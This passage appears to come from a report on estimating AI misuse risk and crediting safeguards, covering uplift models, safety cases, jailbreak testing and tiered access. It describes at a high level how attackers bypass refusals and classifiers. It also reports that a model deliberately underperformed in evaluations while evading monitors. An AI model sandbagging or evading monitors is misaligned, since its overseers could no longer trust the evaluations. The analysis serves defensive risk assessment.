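Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) include this effect in their estimates for cyberattacks in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They also multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, but they let AI raise the first two. They then scale the result by a factor for how the developer offers the model, which is 1 for access through a public service and lower for more restricted access. They calculate that keeping the harm added by AI below $1 billion a year would require restricted access to cut it to about 1.5% of its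 level under public access. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion a year.

The dollar figures are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs for illustration, and started from an estimate of $500 billion a year in cybercrime damage, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They consider their evidence weakest on how well different access conditions work. A safeguard test could supply some of the missing evidence, but it would also have to cover stolen accounts and customers who pass access on to others.

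Clymer and colleagues also assume that attackers make the same requests to the protected model as they would to the helpful-only one, in the same order. A sensible attacker would skip the requests that are hardest to get past the safeguards. Suppose each of the 20 requests in the example saves one week of work. Ten take 0.25 weeks each to get past the safeguards and ten take 1.25 weeks each, for a total of 15 weeks as before. An attacker who uses the AI model only for the easy ten needs 22.5 weeks instead of 25, and uplift rises from 0.16 to 0.28. Developers can allow for this by calculating the fastest mixture of AI help and ordinary work.

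They also treat attempts as independent, although one success could teach other people how to repeat it. They assume that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. The uplift model holds *D* fixed, but an AI model that helped an attacker choose a more damaging target would raise it.

The baseline, *R*_none, is harder to choose. It is the risk if the developer doesn't deploy this model, but other companies' models may still be available. FAR.AI warns in its *AI Security Leaderboard* that attackers stopped by one model could switch to another. If a competitor's poorly protected model already let an attacker finish in 12 weeks, the protected model in the example, which takes 25 weeks, would add no risk. The helpful-only version would add 0.33 successes a year instead of 1.59. This may be a fair estimate of what one release adds, but it is low because of another company's weak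 safeguards, so a developer should also publish the figure without competitors' models.

Estimates of the real inputs are rare. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report, uses historical cases, expert judgement and forecasting to estimate what a capability test result might mean for risk. In one scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths a year.

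If safeguards removed 90% of that increase, as they do in the invented example, about 1,200 expected deaths a year would remain. The developer still has to compare this remaining risk, rather than the percentage reduction, with a threshold it set beforehand.

### The safety case

The uplift estimate is one part of a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as a developer's reasons and evidence for thinking that a particular deployment is safe enough. British regulators formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

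In their example, Clymer and colleagues try to show that a protected AI model does not raise a particular kind of risk above the developer's threshold. Besides the calculation itself, their argument needs ten supporting claims.

| Claim | Support in the example |
|---|---|
| The AI model could raise this risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one route to harm | Experts' reading of the capability tests |
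| The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | The developer's written policies |
| The test requests represent what attackers would ask | Expert judgement |
| The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in the product | The two differ only in how often patching runs, and experts judge that this favours the testers |
| Testers are more competent than novices, with comparable resources and good reasons to try | Hiring, pay and access rules |
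| The AI model behaves the same way in the test as in the product | Arguments that sabotage or deliberate deception is implausible |
| The estimate of time lost to account bans is cautious | A separate test, plus expert judgement about illegal methods |
| The uplift model does not understate the current risk | Expert judgement |
| The simulation does not understate the risk if the safeguards suddenly fail | Expert judgement |
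| The safeguards will stay in place | The developer's policies, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to remove them |

Six of the ten claims rely at least partly on experts. The structure is still useful because a critic can see which judgement to dispute. Someone who thinks the test requests are too mild can challenge that claim without disputing the others.

A conclusion that depends on ten plausible claims can still be weak. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For 95% confidence in the whole argument, each claim would need to be about 99.5% certain. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out this difficulty in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and add that simple ways of combining the claims often depend on doubtful assumptions of independence. For example, if several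 claims rely on the same experts and those experts misjudged the threat, several would probably be false at once. Without assuming independence, the chance that all ten are true could be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

A false claim doesn't necessarily make the release dangerous, because many of the estimates include a margin of caution. The 60% is the chance that the whole argument is sound, and the chance that the risk is below the threshold may be higher. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0, an established method from other industries, to assess how much confidence such an argument deserves and what to do about the remaining risk.

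Murray and colleagues at SaferAI suggest using ranges instead of single figures. They divide a risk into many scenarios and ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each input. They then draw values from those ranges thousands of times to see how the total varies. A developer could do the same with the uplift model. In the worked example, changing only the attackers' average patience from 5 to 50 weeks moves the uplift with safeguards from 0.02 to 0.29, so reporting only 0.16 would hide most of the uncertainty. The SaferAI researchers concede that high confidence is also hard to reach with their method, though less so than with a chain of claims.

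Feakins and colleagues object to how AI researchers write safety cases in general, rather than to the uplift model. In established industries, engineers develop the safety argument from the start of a system's design until its retirement. AI researchers, they argue, mostly wait until a model exists and then argue that tests found nothing wrong with it. They compare this with declaring an aeroplane safe because it didn't crash in testing, without asking how it was designed.

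The criticism only partly fits this safety case, since Clymer and colleagues have the developer keep testing and patching for as long as the AI model is deployed. It does apply to decisions made before deployment. For instance, filtering dangerous material out of the training data would lower the helpful-only curve, but the paper mentions this only in an appendix. The researchers discuss measures outside the AI model, such as strengthening the computer systems that attackers might target, and suggest that a developer could account for them by lowering *D* or the chance of success.

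Feakins and colleagues also dispute the idea that testing can stop once a developer has one convincing argument, replying that in safety engineering the evaluation continues after release. The FAR.AI researchers had traced that idea to a British defence standard.

They also report a different objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A developer that needs a particular conclusion can probably find ten claims that lead to it. The uplift model makes this easy, because small changes in *Q*, the attackers' patience or the baseline can move the result past a threshold. If developers published the inputs alongside the estimate, outsiders could try other values, as they can with the AI Security Institute's interactive version of the model.

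## Choosing the assumption for a particular deployment

An evaluator can make different assumptions about safeguards for different capabilities of the same model. A product's safeguards might deserve credit against a novice who needs months of help with biology, but almost none against a skilled team that needs one piece of exploit code. The choice depends on what the developer offers, who can use it and which attacker the evaluator has in mind. If the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, the evaluator doesn't need to choose.

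### When the model can't do enough harm

A model that can't give an attacker dangerous help with its safeguards off can't give that help after a jailbreak either. In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues show how a developer could argue that its model can't give dangerous help with cyberattacks "even absent any safeguards", which they call an inability argument.

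The developer begins with the easiest ways the model could contribute to serious harm, because a model that can't enable these probably can't enable harder ones. Each route combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the researchers' example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer then picks tasks that stand in for the real attack, such as practice challenges in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string of characters. It sets the limit at the score of a cybersecurity apprentice, who is one skill level above the non-expert. If the model can't raise the non-expert's score to that limit, the developer concludes that this route is not a concern.

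Suppose non-experts solve 4 of 40 challenges on their own and apprentices solve 16. If non-experts with the helpful-only model solve 9, the argument holds, even though the model has more than doubled their score. A modest gain for thousands of people could still lead to more attacks, and Goemans and colleagues want future work to cover the number and scale of attacks as well as the attackers' skill. Starting with novices could also miss a model that is useless to someone who lacks every other skill but saves an expert weeks of work.

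The researchers list other ways the argument could fail. A developer under commercial pressure might choose tasks its model does badly, and a state might train the model on a private collection of software flaws the evaluators don't have. The researchers suggest a cautious limit, so that a model could do somewhat better in the real world than in the tests and still not be dangerous. In the example, the limit might be 12 challenges instead of 16.

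One part of the argument still depends on how the developer offers the model. No test covers a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so Goemans and colleagues propose that the developer watch for new kinds of attack after release, revise the argument when circumstances change, and take the model offline in an emergency. They warn that developers have strong incentives not to do this.

The inability argument is no longer available for some of the strongest models. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level for cyber capability. By 1 September it believed that Astra had. A low score from such a model would also be weaker evidence of inability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection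 when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. That doesn't show that Astra would do so unprompted, but it makes the inability argument harder to defend.

### Six cases

For models that are capable enough to matter, these are reasonable starting points.

| Deployment or threat | Fitting assumption | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The developer releases the weights | Conservative | Users can remove the refusals, and the developer can't block requests, ban users or withdraw the model |
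| Customers can fine-tune the model | Conservative about refusal training, with credit for classifiers and monitoring that testers have tried on fine-tuned versions | Further training can remove refusals, but the developer still runs the model |
| General release behind classifiers and monitoring | Credit the safeguards at their measured strength | A novice who needs sustained help has to keep getting past them |
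| Release to vetted users only | Conservative about what those users can get, with credit for measures that keep other people out | Approved users may face few refusals, so the risk depends mostly on who gets in |
| Harm that needs few requests | Conservative, with credit only for safeguards that act before the answer arrives | Bans and patches come too late |
| Attackers with money and their own jailbreak specialists | Conservative | They can pay for a long search and keep the result private |

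A public model faces novices and well-funded groups at the same time, so the developer should estimate the risk from each group using the assumption about safeguards that fits that group, then add the results. If the developer expects novices to add 0.2 successful attacks a year, counting the effect of safeguards, and well-funded groups to add 0.4, assuming they bypass safeguards, it should compare the total of 0.6 with its threshold.

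Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 is an example of the argument for a general release. Anthropic aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to find, and to use monitoring to detect and stop the ones that worked. An evaluator can check each part of this defence by measuring how much a jailbreak unlocks, how hard it is to find and how long it keeps working. A broad jailbreak that was easy to find and worked for weeks would remove the reason for crediting the safeguards, even if they had done well in earlier tests.

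### Released weights and fine-tuning

Further training can remove most of a model's refusals, as it did in the Safety Gap Toolkit experiments. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a similar case, GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that the company trained further for approved security professionals. The standard Sol completed 1.5% of an internal set of advanced cyber requests. Removing the system-level safeguards raised this only to 2.0%, because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. OpenAI did the training itself and intended this result, so the figures don't show how easily a customer could achieve the same thing.

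A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's service also has less freedom than someone who holds the weights, because the developer can inspect the training examples and keep its classifiers running. Suppose refusal training stops 90% of harmful requests and the classifiers stop 90% of the rest, so that one request in 100 gets through. If a customer's training removes the refusals and the classifiers still stop 90%, one in ten gets through. The developer can still count the classifiers as a safeguard, but it can no longer rely on the original figure. The actual loss could be larger or smaller, because the classifiers might do better or worse on the requests that refusals used to stop.

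OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework covers an existing model's deployment again if the company starts to offer fine-tuning or releases the weights, and its earlier reports on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. Both reports may need replacing, because further training can add capabilities as well as remove refusals. But OpenAI decides whether the old reports still apply, and its internal advisory group settles unclear cases.

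Releasing the weights also removes the chance to correct a mistake. Suppose a model scores 40 with safeguards off, the danger line is 50, and better tools and prompts add five points every six months. The model will reach the line after a year. The developer of a closed model can add safeguards before then, but a developer that has released the weights can't take back the copies. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend more foresight in a safety case for released weights. In this example, a five-year margin would require a starting score of zero, so a fixed danger line is of little use when ability keeps rising. The developer would instead have to argue that the gains will level off or that society will be better defended by then.

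### Products with split access

In June 2026 Anthropic offered one underlying model as Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for trusted partners. OpenAI later divided access to Astra as well. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but limit its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. It then planned to offer access through Daybreak Blue, the tier of its security programme meant for most defenders. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, Anthropic and Google also put their most cyber-capable configurations behind separate access tiers.

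An evaluator needs a separate assumption for each access tier. For the public version of Fable 5 or Astra, the evaluator should test how hard it is to get the restricted abilities out. The restricted version provides much of that ability by design, so an evaluator learns little from trying to jailbreak it. Testers should instead try to obtain an account under false pretences, and measure how soon the developer notices a customer using approved access for something else.

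Under OpenAI's framework, a developer can claim that malicious users can't get the dangerous help, that monitoring will stop them in time, or that the people with access won't misuse it. A public release depends mainly on the first two claims, while a release to vetted users depends more on the third. OpenAI tries to support the third claim with identity checks, monitoring, legal attestations and limits on approved uses, and from September 2026 it required individual Daybreak accounts to use hardware security keys.

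The more accounts have access, the more likely it is that at least one will be stolen. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports OpenAI's claim that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. Suppose each account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one is stolen that year is about 3% with 30 accounts and about 95% with 3,000. Monitoring might catch the thief before any harm is done, but an evaluator shouldn't treat thousands of approved users like a small group of testers.

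Splitting access is a good compromise when the dangerous abilities are easy to separate from the ordinary ones. Cybersecurity is a difficult case because defenders and attackers make similar requests. OpenAI expected that, at launch, Astra's safeguards would hinder legitimate work more than it wanted. A developer in this position faces pressure to loosen the public version or admit more people to the restricted one, and either change would require a new assessment.

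### Few requests and well-funded attackers

If an attacker needs only two answers, testers should judge how hard the safeguards are to bypass by the time it takes to get those answers, and should count monitoring only if it acts before then. OpenAI's framework covers only capabilities whose harm is immediate or impossible to remedy, so patches and bans should generally count for little in these cases. Account checks, refusals and classifiers can still count if testers have measured how long they delay a single good answer.

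For well-funded attackers, a useful test measures how protection falls as the number of attempts rises. OpenAI ran a test like this on Astra, in which attackers adapted their requests to its answers. For a budget of *n* attempts, the model passed only if it avoided unsafe help in all of them, which is a much harder standard than an average refusal rate. On a different set of jailbreak tests for cyber requests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt were an independent draw from that set, an attacker would have a 59% chance of at least one success against Astra in ten attempts. The product's classifiers and monitoring should lower that chance, but a group with many accounts can make far more than ten attempts.

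Even assuming that safeguards have been bypassed may not be cautious enough when the potential misuser is a state. Its specialists could get more out of the model than the evaluators did, especially if they have better data or steal the weights. But the model may add little to what a state can already do, so the estimated risk can be low even under this assumption.

### Whether comparable models should change the choice

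If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, a developer's safeguards may prevent little harm. Anthropic made a version of this argument for Fable 5, saying that its safeguards made the model's risks comparable to those of models already on the market. During the dispute over the model's suspension, Anthropic also tested whether weaker models could do what the jailbreak had let Fable 5 do.

Under the marginal-risk clause in its 2025 framework, OpenAI could lower its own requirements if another company released a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported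 criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it.

The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards hinder legitimate users and achieve little if a misuser can simply switch products. The Vanguard USA reports a similar complaint about Daybreak Blue from some security researchers, who say its limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers using open-weight models with the guardrails removed. That is a reason to give vetted defenders more access, but not necessarily to weaken the public version. The strength of the complaint also depends on whether the open-weight models are as good as Daybreak Blue at the relevant tasks.

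The least careful company could set the standard for everyone. Suppose three companies have safeguards that take 1,000 hours to bypass, and a fourth releases a comparable model whose safeguards take 10. If all three had OpenAI's clause, each could argue for weakening its safeguards to 20 hours, since they would still be more protective than the fourth company's and the change would add little risk. If all three did so and the fourth company then improved its safeguards to 1,000 hours, attackers would have three weak products to choose from instead of one. The clause does not explicitly require the three companies to restore their old safeguards when this happens.

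OpenAI limits the problem by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021 when it judges whether the model has reached its High level for biology, so a competitor's model can't make OpenAI's look less dangerous. Other companies' models still affect OpenAI's later decision about whether its safeguards are sufficient, even when it doesn't invoke the clause. These rules may change, because OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it needed an approach extending beyond its current framework.

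The availability of comparable models should change the estimate of how much risk a release adds, but not of how well its safeguards work. A developer might reasonably conclude that a weakly protected model adds little risk, but it shouldn't describe the model as hard to misuse. The comparison has to involve the same attacker and the same task. Released weights provide a fairly permanent baseline because nobody can recall them. The developer of a closed model might fix its safeguards or withdraw it at any time, so a decision that relies on such a model should have an expiry date.

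### Writing the assumption down

The developer should briefly state which attacker it considered and what would make its conclusion obsolete. The statement below is for an imaginary model. Its risk figures use the invented example from the risk calculation, with 14 weeks of evasion time instead of 15.

> This assessment covers novices with a basic science background and up to $30,000 who need 50 answers about one route to a biological weapon. It does not cover states, or experts who need only a few answers. With refusals removed and classifiers off, the model would add about 1.6 successful attacks a year. The developer counts refusal training, classifiers and patching on the public version as safeguards, but not identity checks, because nobody has tested them. Ten paid testers spent 3,000 hours in total trying to bypass the safeguards. One got all 50 answers after 560 hours, including the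 time spent finding new jailbreaks when old ones stopped working, and the estimate uses that figure. In six exercises, the developer blocked a jailbreak two to nine days after its first use, and testers had nine days with each jailbreak. With these safeguards, the model would add about 0.2 successful attacks a year, which is below the developer's limit of 0.5. The assessment becomes void, and the developer will reassess, if it changes the model, offers fine-tuning or releases the weights; if anyone gets the 50 answers in under 560 hours; if a jailbreak stays open for more than nine days; if the classifiers stop running for more than a day; or if the score with safeguards off rises by five points. Otherwise it expires after six months.

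This is more useful than a claim that the safeguards are "robust", because an outsider can dispute a specific number. Someone who thinks one success among ten testers is too little evidence could ask what happens if evasion takes 280 hours, or seven weeks. In the invented example, halving the evasion time to seven weeks raises the uplift from about 0.2 to 0.66, which is over the limit. The developer should publish this result too, because the developer's conclusion depends on a single tester.

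The statement should also specify how the developer will respond to each event that voids it. OpenAI promises in its framework that if it finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will check the information and review the safeguards, but it gives no numerical threshold for that review. Goemans and colleagues recommend writing down beforehand how the developer will revise its argument and how it will take the model offline. Otherwise, the company will have to make these rules after a jailbreak, while it is losing customers.

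### Common mistakes

A developer can easily credit the same safeguard twice by accident. Suppose a model would score 80 if it never refused, but the version in the capability test still refuses half the questions and scores 40. The developer then finds that refusal training stops 90% of harmful requests, and reduces the score to 4. The correct figure on this method is 8 (10% of 80), because the score of 40 already reflected some of the refusals. The developer also double-counts if testers lose 60 hours to account bans during a safeguard test and it adds another 60 hours for bans afterwards. In the statement above, the 560 hours already include the effect of patching, so the developer couldn't lower its risk estimate again for the days when no jailbreak was available.

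A result for an old model can also mislead people about a new one. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities, and OpenAI claims that it beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. Astra's score with safeguards off is therefore not an upper limit for the newer product. Testing old jailbreaks on each new model, as OpenAI does, is a good way to find out whether known weaknesses have returned, but it doesn't measure how hard it would be to find a new jailbreak. Even if bypassing the safeguards still takes 300 hours, that is a weaker deterrent when the model behind them is twice as useful.

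A developer can change a product without changing the model. On 29 September 2026, for example, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card about dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works for days without supervision may help an attacker more than a chat window does, and its work may reach monitors in a different form. Before relying on earlier tests, an evaluator should check whether they covered that use.

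Testers can also measure the wrong configuration. OpenAI published cyber results for Astra that reflect Daybreak Blue access, and noted that they don't describe the default product. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. If testers keep using flagged accounts, they will face stricter safeguards than an attacker with a new account, and will overestimate how long that attacker would need to bypass them.

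Some safeguards address dangers other than misuse. Astra's misalignment monitor looks for the model taking actions that nobody authorised, and in ChatGPT it may pause a task and ask the user to review the action. This could prevent an accident if the user is honest, but a criminal would probably approve the action. An evaluator estimating misuse should count only the protection the monitor provides when the user wants the harm to happen.
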